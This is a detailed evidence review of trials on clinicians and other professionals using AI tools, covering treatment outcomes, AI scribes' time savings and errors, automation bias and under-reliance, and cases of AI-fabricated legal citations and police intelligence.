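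Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likeliest reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of patients in the AI Consult group but only 8.6% of the controls. Another, Pipeline, supplied 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI Consult officers happened to work, the tool will look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

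| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 failures in 2,000 patients (3%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 in 2,000 (0.75%) | 30 in 3,000 (1%) |
| **Both clinics** | **75 in 4,000 (1.9%)** | **70 in 4,000 (1.75%)** |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because more of the patients seen with it attended clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model accounts for it by allowing each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and differences between individual officers may have contributed. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it deserves some extra caution because the adjustment changed the direction of the result.

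### What the trial can rule out

The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5, which lies outside the confidence interval, so the trial is good evidence against an effect that large.

The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they don't rule out a benefit or a slight harm. A rough calculation from the planning assumptions suggests the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 25% reduction in failures. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

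Several features of the trial may also have made the tool look less useful. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult and learned from it. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the effect of ordinary use.

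When the physicians graded 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes. But the trial showed no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or the management of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of those comparisons involved too few patients to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to treat a better-rated record as proof of better care.

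The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The extra three minutes seen in 2025 did not recur, perhaps because officers had become quicker with the tool or because the two studies measured time differently. The model cost about four US cents per patient. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. That saving would more than cover the cost of running the model, but not necessarily the cost of building and supporting the system.

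### How officers responded to red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, looking separately at the advice and at what the officer did with it.

| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| **Quality of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| **Officer's response** | |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
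| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |
| **Physicians' view of that response** | |
| Justified | 284 |
| Not justified | 716 |

About 92% of the advice was safe, yet the physicians considered 71.6% of the officers' responses to it unjustified. Refusals can't explain most of these, because officers rejected only 232 alerts. Full acceptances and refusals together totaled 427, so even if the physicians had faulted all of them, at least 289 of the unjustified responses would have come from officers who followed only part of the advice. For example, an officer might add a missing diagnosis but not order the test that should go with it.

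Most of these failures look like under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, partly because of which cases the physicians reviewed. A red alert appears only when the model flags something the officer has done, so the sample contains only cases where the model's output conflicted with the officer's decision. It also contains only 42 pieces of bad advice, too few to show how well officers recognise such advice.

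The physicians' verdicts may also be somewhat harsh. An officer could have had a good reason that she didn't record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Safe advice isn't always useful. The officer who spoke to NPR said the recommendations were seldom wrong, but she found them helpful only about half the time.

Even with those allowances, officers seem to have left much good advice unused, which may help explain why the trial found no clear benefit for patients. Training that only warns clinicians about AI errors would not address this problem and could make it worse.

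### Minutes saved by AI scribes

AI Consult aims to prevent errors, whereas hospitals mostly buy AI scribes to save time. Two randomised trials have tested them in ordinary clinics.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to write notes with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with a rival product called Nabla, or in their usual way. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

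The time saved per note is modest. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians using the AI scribe Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group also became 18 seconds faster without a scribe, so about 23 seconds of the fall can be attributed to Nabla. At that rate, a physician who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes.

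In the second trial, 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system received Abridge's scribe in three waves, in random order. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a saving of 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day after excluding some implausible readings. The reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction.

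Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the published estimate of time saved as 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* puts it at 30 minutes, which is too high.

Differences in usage may explain part of the gap between the trials. UCLA physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, while the median use in Wisconsin was 71%. The Wisconsin practitioners had also volunteered and completed training before they began.

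The study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems falls between the two, though it was not randomised. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that scribe users spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone into other work in the record, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Healthcare in Europe reports relative reductions of 10% for documentation time and 3% for total time in the record.

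Clinicians who used a scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and saw one more patient a week, according to TechTarget. People tend to keep using a tool that works for them, so reluctant users might not gain as much if they used a scribe more.

Reviews that combine many studies differ on the size of the effect. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, though results varied widely and the methods were generally weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found a smaller average reduction in documentation time, and its results were also consistent with no effect.

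### Burnout and other benefits

The effects on burnout look larger than the time savings, especially in studies without a control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that drop might have happened without the scribe, for instance because clinicians enjoyed taking part in something new.

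The randomised trials support a benefit to practitioners' wellbeing, though a less certain one. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, although their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected their answers about their own wellbeing.

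A co-leader of the five-system study told Healthcare in Europe that such modest time savings probably don't fully explain the change in burnout. The Wisconsin practitioners who gave interviews described a lower mental load and more attention to the patient. A scribe may therefore be worth having even if it doesn't shorten the doctor's workday.

Employers can also save money by using fewer human scribes. At the Wisconsin system, the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the AI scribe spread, and costs fell by $4.4 million.

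### Errors in the drafted notes

UCLA physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so these reports leave out any omissions that a busy reviewer overlooked.

AI drafts can be better organised than clinicians' own notes but slightly less accurate. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' notes overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40) but lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). With only 18 pairs, the accuracy gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the mistakes may be harder to catch, because a tidy note gives the reader less reason to look for them.

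Some errors are easier to catch than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic whose scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". The clinic also found a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy, although the patient had only described past cancer treatment. This second error is harder to catch because the sentence is grammatical and medically possible, so only someone who remembers or checks the conversation will know it is wrong.

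In Wisconsin, professional coders checked billing diagnoses against the documentation and scored notes made with the scribe 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for notes written without it. This gain is useful for the hospital's accounts, but a note can support its billing code and still omit a symptom.

### Aviation, driving, law and policing

No field trial appears to have measured how much time LLMs save, or how many errors they prevent, for pilots, controllers, dispatchers or professional drivers. The best results in those fields come from studies of other technology.

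Some of the strongest evidence on driving systems comes from crash records. Cicchino (2017), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with both forward-collision warning and automatic braking struck the vehicle ahead in about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without these systems. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied two US trucking companies that combined dashboard cameras with coaching from managers. Recorded safety events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other, but the reductions can't be attributed to the cameras alone because drivers were also coached.

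In aviation, Helmke and colleagues (2016) tested speech recognition that used controllers' spoken instructions to update the aircraft labels on their radar screens, a task similar to an AI scribe's. The system cut the work of maintaining labels to about a third. Alaska Airlines has reported that its route-planning software, Flyways, saved 480,000 gallons of fuel in a six-month trial.

| Reported gain | Technology | Kind of evidence |
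|---|---|---|
| About half as many rear-end crashes | Collision warning with automatic braking | Field data |
| Safety events down by more than a third to about half | Cameras with human coaching | Field data |
| Two-thirds less work updating radar labels | Speech recognition | Simulation |
| 480,000 gallons of fuel in six months | Route suggestions to dispatchers | Airline's own claim |

Automatic braking also differs from decision support because it acts without waiting for the driver to read and assess a suggestion. We can therefore infer little from its success about advice that a professional has to check.

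Researchers have run some direct tests of LLMs in law and policing. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students realistic legal tasks and found that GPT-4 made them faster on every task, with small and inconsistent gains in quality. Practising lawyers may need to spend longer checking than the students did, because an invented citation could harm a real client. Adams and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department and found that officers with an AI drafting tool did not complete their reports any faster.

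### The net saving after checking

A fair estimate of time saved has to include the work that the model creates:

**net saving = time without the model − (time to prompt + time to read + time to verify)**

Reading includes routine editing, and verification includes correcting whatever the check finds. Published savings often leave part of this out.

In a Toronto simulation, the time an AI scribe appeared to save depended on what was measured. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, had nine physicians see members of the research team playing patients, with and without a scribe. Documentation time fell by 69% with the scribe, from 329 seconds to 100, but this counted typing, handwriting and pasting, not reading the draft. The time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 seconds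 to 209, though the increase could be due to chance.

The whole encounter took 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without it, a difference of about a minute that could be due to chance. Much of the typing the scribe replaced had happened with the patient in the room, so removing it freed the physician's hands and attention more than it shortened the visit. The comparison is also imperfect because physicians saw different patients with and without the scribe.

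The UCLA results allow a rough estimate of how much checking would use up the time a scribe saves. Without Nabla, its users would probably have spent about 252 seconds on each note, assuming they sped up as much as the control group. They averaged 229 seconds, but used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole 23-second difference came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per drafted note.

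Now suppose the draft lists five medicines with their doses, one allergy and two examination findings. That makes 13 details to check, counting names and doses separately. If the physician takes six seconds to find each one in the transcript, the sum is:

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Writing the note without the scribe | 252 |
| Starting the scribe | about 0 |
| Reading and editing the draft | −174 |
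| Verifying 13 details at 6 seconds each | −78 |
| **Net saving** | **0** |

The result depends on two assumptions, that each detail takes six seconds to check and that the note contains 13 of them. With ten details, the physician would still save 18 seconds, but with 16 the note would take 18 seconds longer than without the scribe. Searching the transcript for details in the note can't reveal what the note omits, so a more thorough check would mean comparing the draft with the whole conversation. Replaying a 15-minute visit at double speed takes 450 seconds, nearly six times what the scribe saves before any checking.

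Checking only the five doses would take 30 seconds and leave a saving of 48 seconds. Whether that is safe depends on where the particular scribe tends to make mistakes, which tool-specific training could teach. The UCLA trial measured the time saved with whatever checking physicians chose to do, and it does not show that this checking was enough.

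## How do professionals go wrong when they check the model?

In a 2026 trial with GPT-5, professionals failed to use correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes far more often than they accepted wrong advice, though most warnings about AI concern the latter. Experience helps people catch wrong advice in their own field, though not reliably, and there is no good evidence that it stops them from rejecting correct advice.

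An early trial showed how much of a good model's accuracy can be lost when physicians use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

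Two things could explain why the physicians with GPT-4 did not do better. They wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone, so the physicians may have received worse answers. Or they may have received good answers and not used them. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but some later studies showed every participant the same prepared advice, so differences in prompting could not explain their results.

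### Attention moves to other work

When a tool is usually right, people shift their effort from checking it to other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated this in a flight simulation. Volunteers steered, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated engine monitor. They missed many failures when doing all three tasks, especially if the monitor had been consistently reliable, but caught nearly all of them when watching the monitor was their only task.

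No comparable experiment seems to exist for professionals checking LLM text. A doctor using an LLM during a consultation has a similar problem, because the advice changes on the screen while the patient is talking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested such a system with 13 Spanish family physicians. Each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Consultations with the assistant took 35 seconds longer on average. The assistant tended to help less when the physician had completed more consultations in the previous two hours. This would fit with tired people using advice less well, but the pattern could be chance.

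A kidney medicine trial may contain another sign of reduced effort. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 clinicians, mostly French nephrologists. One group diagnosed written cases unaided. The other gave a first answer, saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. The first answers in the GPT-5 group included the correct diagnosis 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the unaided group. Neither group had seen any advice at that point, so the two figures should have been similar.

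One possible explanation is that clinicians try less hard when they know that help is coming. This is an inference, and chance or differences in the cases people completed may account for some of the gap. If clinicians do try less hard, asking for a first answer before showing the advice protects independent judgement less than it seems to. Accuracy in the GPT-5 group rose from 25.4% to 57.5% after the advice, but because of the gap, it is fairer to measure the benefit against the unaided group's 37.2%.

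### Fluent text reads as competent

Readers often take clear, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This works fairly well with human colleagues, whose hesitation usually shows, but not with an LLM.

The effect of fluency itself is largely untested, but researchers have examined whether a faulty explanation makes professionals less likely to follow the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis, known as a chain of thought.

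When the chain-of-thought diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was sound and 94.0% if it contained errors. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they verified the reasoning. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and skimmed the explanation. In the other two formats, agreement was lower when the explanation contained errors, at 81.2% rather than 90.1% for the single diagnosis and 75.0% rather than 87.7% for the list.

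Users are poor judges of whether the advice is helping them. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although those who saw the chain of thought were almost 10 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the list.

### The first answer anchors judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the list of five diagnoses appeared to increase anchoring, even though doctors learn to consider several possibilities in order to avoid it. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list still gave that diagnosis 63–80% of the time, compared with about 25–31% for the other two formats.

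Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people choose from it and stop thinking about what it leaves out. They draw on older research with fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a breakdown. People who see a diagram with missing branches tend to underestimate how much is missing.

The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. Judging by its accuracy figures, it was wrong on seven of the 20 cases with a list, but on only four with a chain of thought. Radiologists may also find the extra cases hard. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong, the chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage, and the list group scored slightly higher (95.8% against 94.0%). The experiment is a good reason to test a list before relying on it as a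 safeguard, but it is not a good reason to assume that step-by-step explanations are safe.

In the Spanish consultation study, the assistant also ran when physicians could not see it. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians reached its diagnosis without its influence, which gives a baseline that helps separate anchoring from shared error.

| Physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
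|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

In the study, physicians made the same mistake as the assistant 57% of the time when they saw its wrong suggestion and 40% of the time when they did not. Without the second figure, the assistant would have appeared to mislead physicians 57% of the time. Only the difference of about 17 percentage points can count as automation bias, and it was not statistically significant.

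Seeing the assistant's suggestion made physicians more likely to agree with it, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have moved towards its suggestions in general, with little ability to tell good ones from bad. Their diagnoses still improved overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

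The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often physicians made the right diagnosis when the assistant was wrong. If every match with a right suggestion was a correct first diagnosis, they did so in six of the 51 cases where they could see the wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 where it was hidden. These numbers are small, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, but they suggest that the share of wrong advice that professionals correct (c in the accuracy formula) can be very low.

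### The checker has no independent source

To check a model's advice, a professional needs something to compare it with. The Spanish study prohibited outside reference sources, so physicians who doubted a suggestion could question the patient further but could not look anything up. This restriction made the experiment better controlled, but it probably exaggerates how little doctors can do to check advice in practice.

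*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cardiologists had better evidence for checking AMIE's work, because AMIE worked from written test reports while they also had the original scans and traces.

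In one case AMIE described abnormal muscle ridges in the left side of the heart, which the imaging report did not mention. This was a hallucination, meaning plausible output with no basis in the evidence. When the cardiologist asked about it, AMIE withdrew the claim. In another case, AMIE concluded that two measurements of heart function contradicted each other, so one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right. The patient had received treatment between the two tests, but AMIE did not have the dates.

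In both cases the useful check was against the patient's record. A model that changes its answer when a doctor objects may also do so when the doctor is wrong, so AMIE's self-corrections are less reassuring than they seem.

The cardiologists using AMIE reported a hallucination of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases. This count leaves out any hallucinations they missed, so the data don't establish O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists who oversee the system identify most hallucinations. Subspecialists later reviewed the finished assessments without knowing which ones had involved AMIE, but they did not audit AMIE's own output. To measure how many hallucinations go uncaught, someone else would have to find all of them in that output and check which ones reached the final assessments.

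The blinded review supports an overall benefit. The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. They found important omissions in 17.8% of assessments with AMIE and 37.4% without. A well-equipped specialist overseeing the model can therefore produce better work, even if nobody knows how many of the model's errors the specialist catches.

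### Right advice goes unused

In the kidney medicine trial, GPT-5's suggestion was right in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong. Clinicians corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left 93 wrong. Because the suggestion was already on the screen, poor prompting can't explain the failures. Across all the trial's cases, GPT-5 alone reached 77.1% accuracy, almost 20 percentage points above the clinicians who had its advice.

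By contrast, Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This probably makes the clinicians look more resistant to wrong advice than they were. The 69 seem to be all the correct first answers in the GPT-5 group, including those followed by correct advice, so fewer than 69 must have been followed by wrong advice. Even so, the 93 missed corrections far outnumber the single harmful change.

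The Kenyan review of red alerts found much the same pattern in real clinics.

Clinicians have some reason to be wary of a diagnosis they don't recognise. They can't easily tell a brilliant suggestion from a wild one, and keeping their own answer feels like the responsible choice. Interviews that Bentegeac and colleagues cite suggest that physicians judge AI answers by what they already think. This helps them reject bad advice that conflicts with their knowledge, but they also reject good advice that would have added to it, and doctors often need help most when the right answer looks unfamiliar.

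Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view, can lead doctors to accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones, because they scrutinise a suggestion much more closely when it contradicts their hunch than when it matches.

### What expertise protects against

Two experiments on breast imaging compared people with different amounts of experience, and their results differ on how much protection experience gives. Both used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is.

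In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and the supposed system was not an LLM. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 gave the wrong category.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents in Turkey. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional cases that described the findings in words, without images. Each case came with an estimated cancer risk, and half of the estimates residents saw were deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

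| Participants | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Dratsch and colleagues: BI-RADS category** | | |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| **Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: choice of next step** | | |
| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

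In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy, while in the Turkish study, residents with only four or five years of training lost almost none. This may be because the radiologists read mammograms and the residents read written reports. A written report already lists the findings, so a resident who knows what they mean can see at once that a low risk estimate is wrong. A radiologist reading a mammogram first has to decide what is there, and the suggestion can affect that judgement too.

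The junior residents seem to have doubted the wrong estimates but lacked the knowledge to act on their doubts. Their median confidence in those estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the senior residents. In cancer cases, they chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. General advice to be sceptical would probably not have helped them much, because they needed to know more about breast imaging.

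Neither comparison includes readers without any advice, so the falls reflect both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. The Turkish study also can't separate the effect of seniority from that of specialist training, because all the senior residents had completed a breast imaging rotation. Sánchez seems right to treat simulated reading experiments of this kind as a signal of harm rather than a demonstration of it.

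Experienced professionals also make mistakes when they check a model. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 13.6 years in medicine, yet those who saw lists followed most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Senior people can also be too confident to accept a correct alert that contradicts them. In the kidney medicine trial, the benefit of GPT-5 did not differ significantly by specialty or experience, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

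Expertise in one subject offers little protection against the model's errors in another, and clinicians often ask LLMs about subjects outside their own. Less skilled physicians may still gain the most. In the Spanish study, the quarter of physicians with the lowest unaided accuracy improved by about 35 percentage points with the assistant, while the top quarter showed no clear change. Some of that contrast is a statistical artefact, because physicians who did badly on the unaided cases by chance would be placed in the lowest quarter and then appear to improve. The same problem affects the finding that the assistant helped most on hard cases and slightly reduced accuracy on the easiest ones.

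### Invented cases in an English court

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court ruled on two referrals about lawyers who had put false material before a court. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. Anyone who entered the number in the free National Archives database would have seen the mismatch.

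The barrister had also written that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the word in the Act is "may". Catching this error required reading the section of the Act, because confirming that the cited cases existed would not have revealed it.

The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. The claimant's solicitor and paralegal passed the request to the barrister several times but did not look for the cases themselves. Their law centre did not normally check a barrister's citations. Eventually the solicitor and paralegal sent a reply that the barrister had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". They were asking the barrister whether the barrister's own text was right, much as a doctor might ask a model whether it is sure. A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

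The barrister denied using AI for the research, but later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The case therefore shows that the citations were false and that nobody on her side checked them, but not where they came from. The source is clearer in the second referral, where a solicitor had relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

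The High Court applied lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI. Lawyers who use it for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. They have the same duty when someone else did the research, just as they do with a trainee's work. Barristers must not recklessly mislead the court, and solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them. Professional bodies had already warned about invented citations, and the barrister said she knew AI was "not a reliable source", so warnings evidently don't ensure that lawyers check their citations.

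Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025, and many involve people representing themselves. The list can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no false citations, or how many false citations went unnoticed. Courts are also unusually good at exposing this kind of mistake, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case, while a patient's record has no opposing side to check it.

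### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv not attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The force later gave the city's safety advisory group a written report supporting the recommendation. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023.

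There was no such match. In a letter of preliminary findings, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Chief Inspector of Constabulary Cooke (2026) reports that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee from the force contradicted him. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Copilot had been used. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary counted his earlier denial among the force's misleading communications.

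Checking the claim against West Ham's published results would have taken a minute. They show that the club played Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition. The duty to check was clear without any rule on AI, because the chair of the advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the report's material never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concludes that the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

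The false match was not in the spoken briefing that the advisory group heard before giving its advice on 16 October, though press coverage has sometimes made the match sound like the reason for the ban. The written report was for a meeting on 24 October, at which the group intended to consider the matter afresh, so the error could have affected that second decision.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only one to Copilot, so a rule that covered only AI output would have left most of the errors in place. One of the others was the claim that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told his inspectors that the number was 1,200. Cooke attributes the force's overstated case partly to confirmation bias. Officers who did not check exaggerated claims from people were unlikely to check one from Copilot.

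### Do these findings apply to stronger models?

None of these trials used a model released in 2026. Most used GPT-4 or a closely related model, the cardiology trial used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the kidney medicine trial used GPT-5, released in August 2025. The error rates from these trials are out of date, so a hospital shouldn't use them to predict how often a current model will be wrong.

Findings about how people check models are more likely to last than findings about the models themselves, because a software update doesn't make people better at checking. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score 16 points higher than that of the physicians who used it. In kidney medicine, GPT-5 outperformed its users by almost 20 percentage points. The cases and scoring differed too much for these figures to show a trend, but neither result is evidence that a better model closes the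 gap on its own.

By the accuracy formula, under-reliance may reduce accuracy more than automation bias does as models improve. The wrong advice that remains could also be harder to spot. For instance, tools that search real databases should invent fewer cases, but they can still cite a real case for a point it doesn't support. A lawyer would have to read the judgment to notice, which takes much longer than confirming that the case exists.

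## Does a course in AI make professionals safer users?

No trial has yet shown that a general course in AI makes professionals better at catching a language model's mistakes. In the medical trials cited most often on this question, every participant received the course, so the trials can't show what it changed. Researchers in other fields have assigned training at random, and their results suggest that it affects how much people use a model and what they ask it. But the two studies that most directly tested whether training helps people resist wrong answers found no benefit.

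### Two trials in which every physician took the course

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran both trials, using written cases and physicians in Pakistan.

The earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested access to GPT-4o. In the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar (2025) promised every participant at least 10 hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS puts the final figure at 20 hours. After the course, a randomly chosen half of the physicians could use GPT-4o alongside their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. Both groups had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or contradicted each one, and for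 sensible next steps.

The 58 physicians who finished averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o helped these physicians, but we can't tell from it whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Physicians who hadn't taken the course might have gained 10 points from GPT-4o, or the same 27.5. The abstract nevertheless presents the result as "underscoring the critical need for AI education".

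The later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

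Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The difference after adjustment was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

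The fall is partly due to good advice that the second group didn't receive. The trial had no group working without advice, so it can't show how often a planted error misled a physician who would otherwise have been right.

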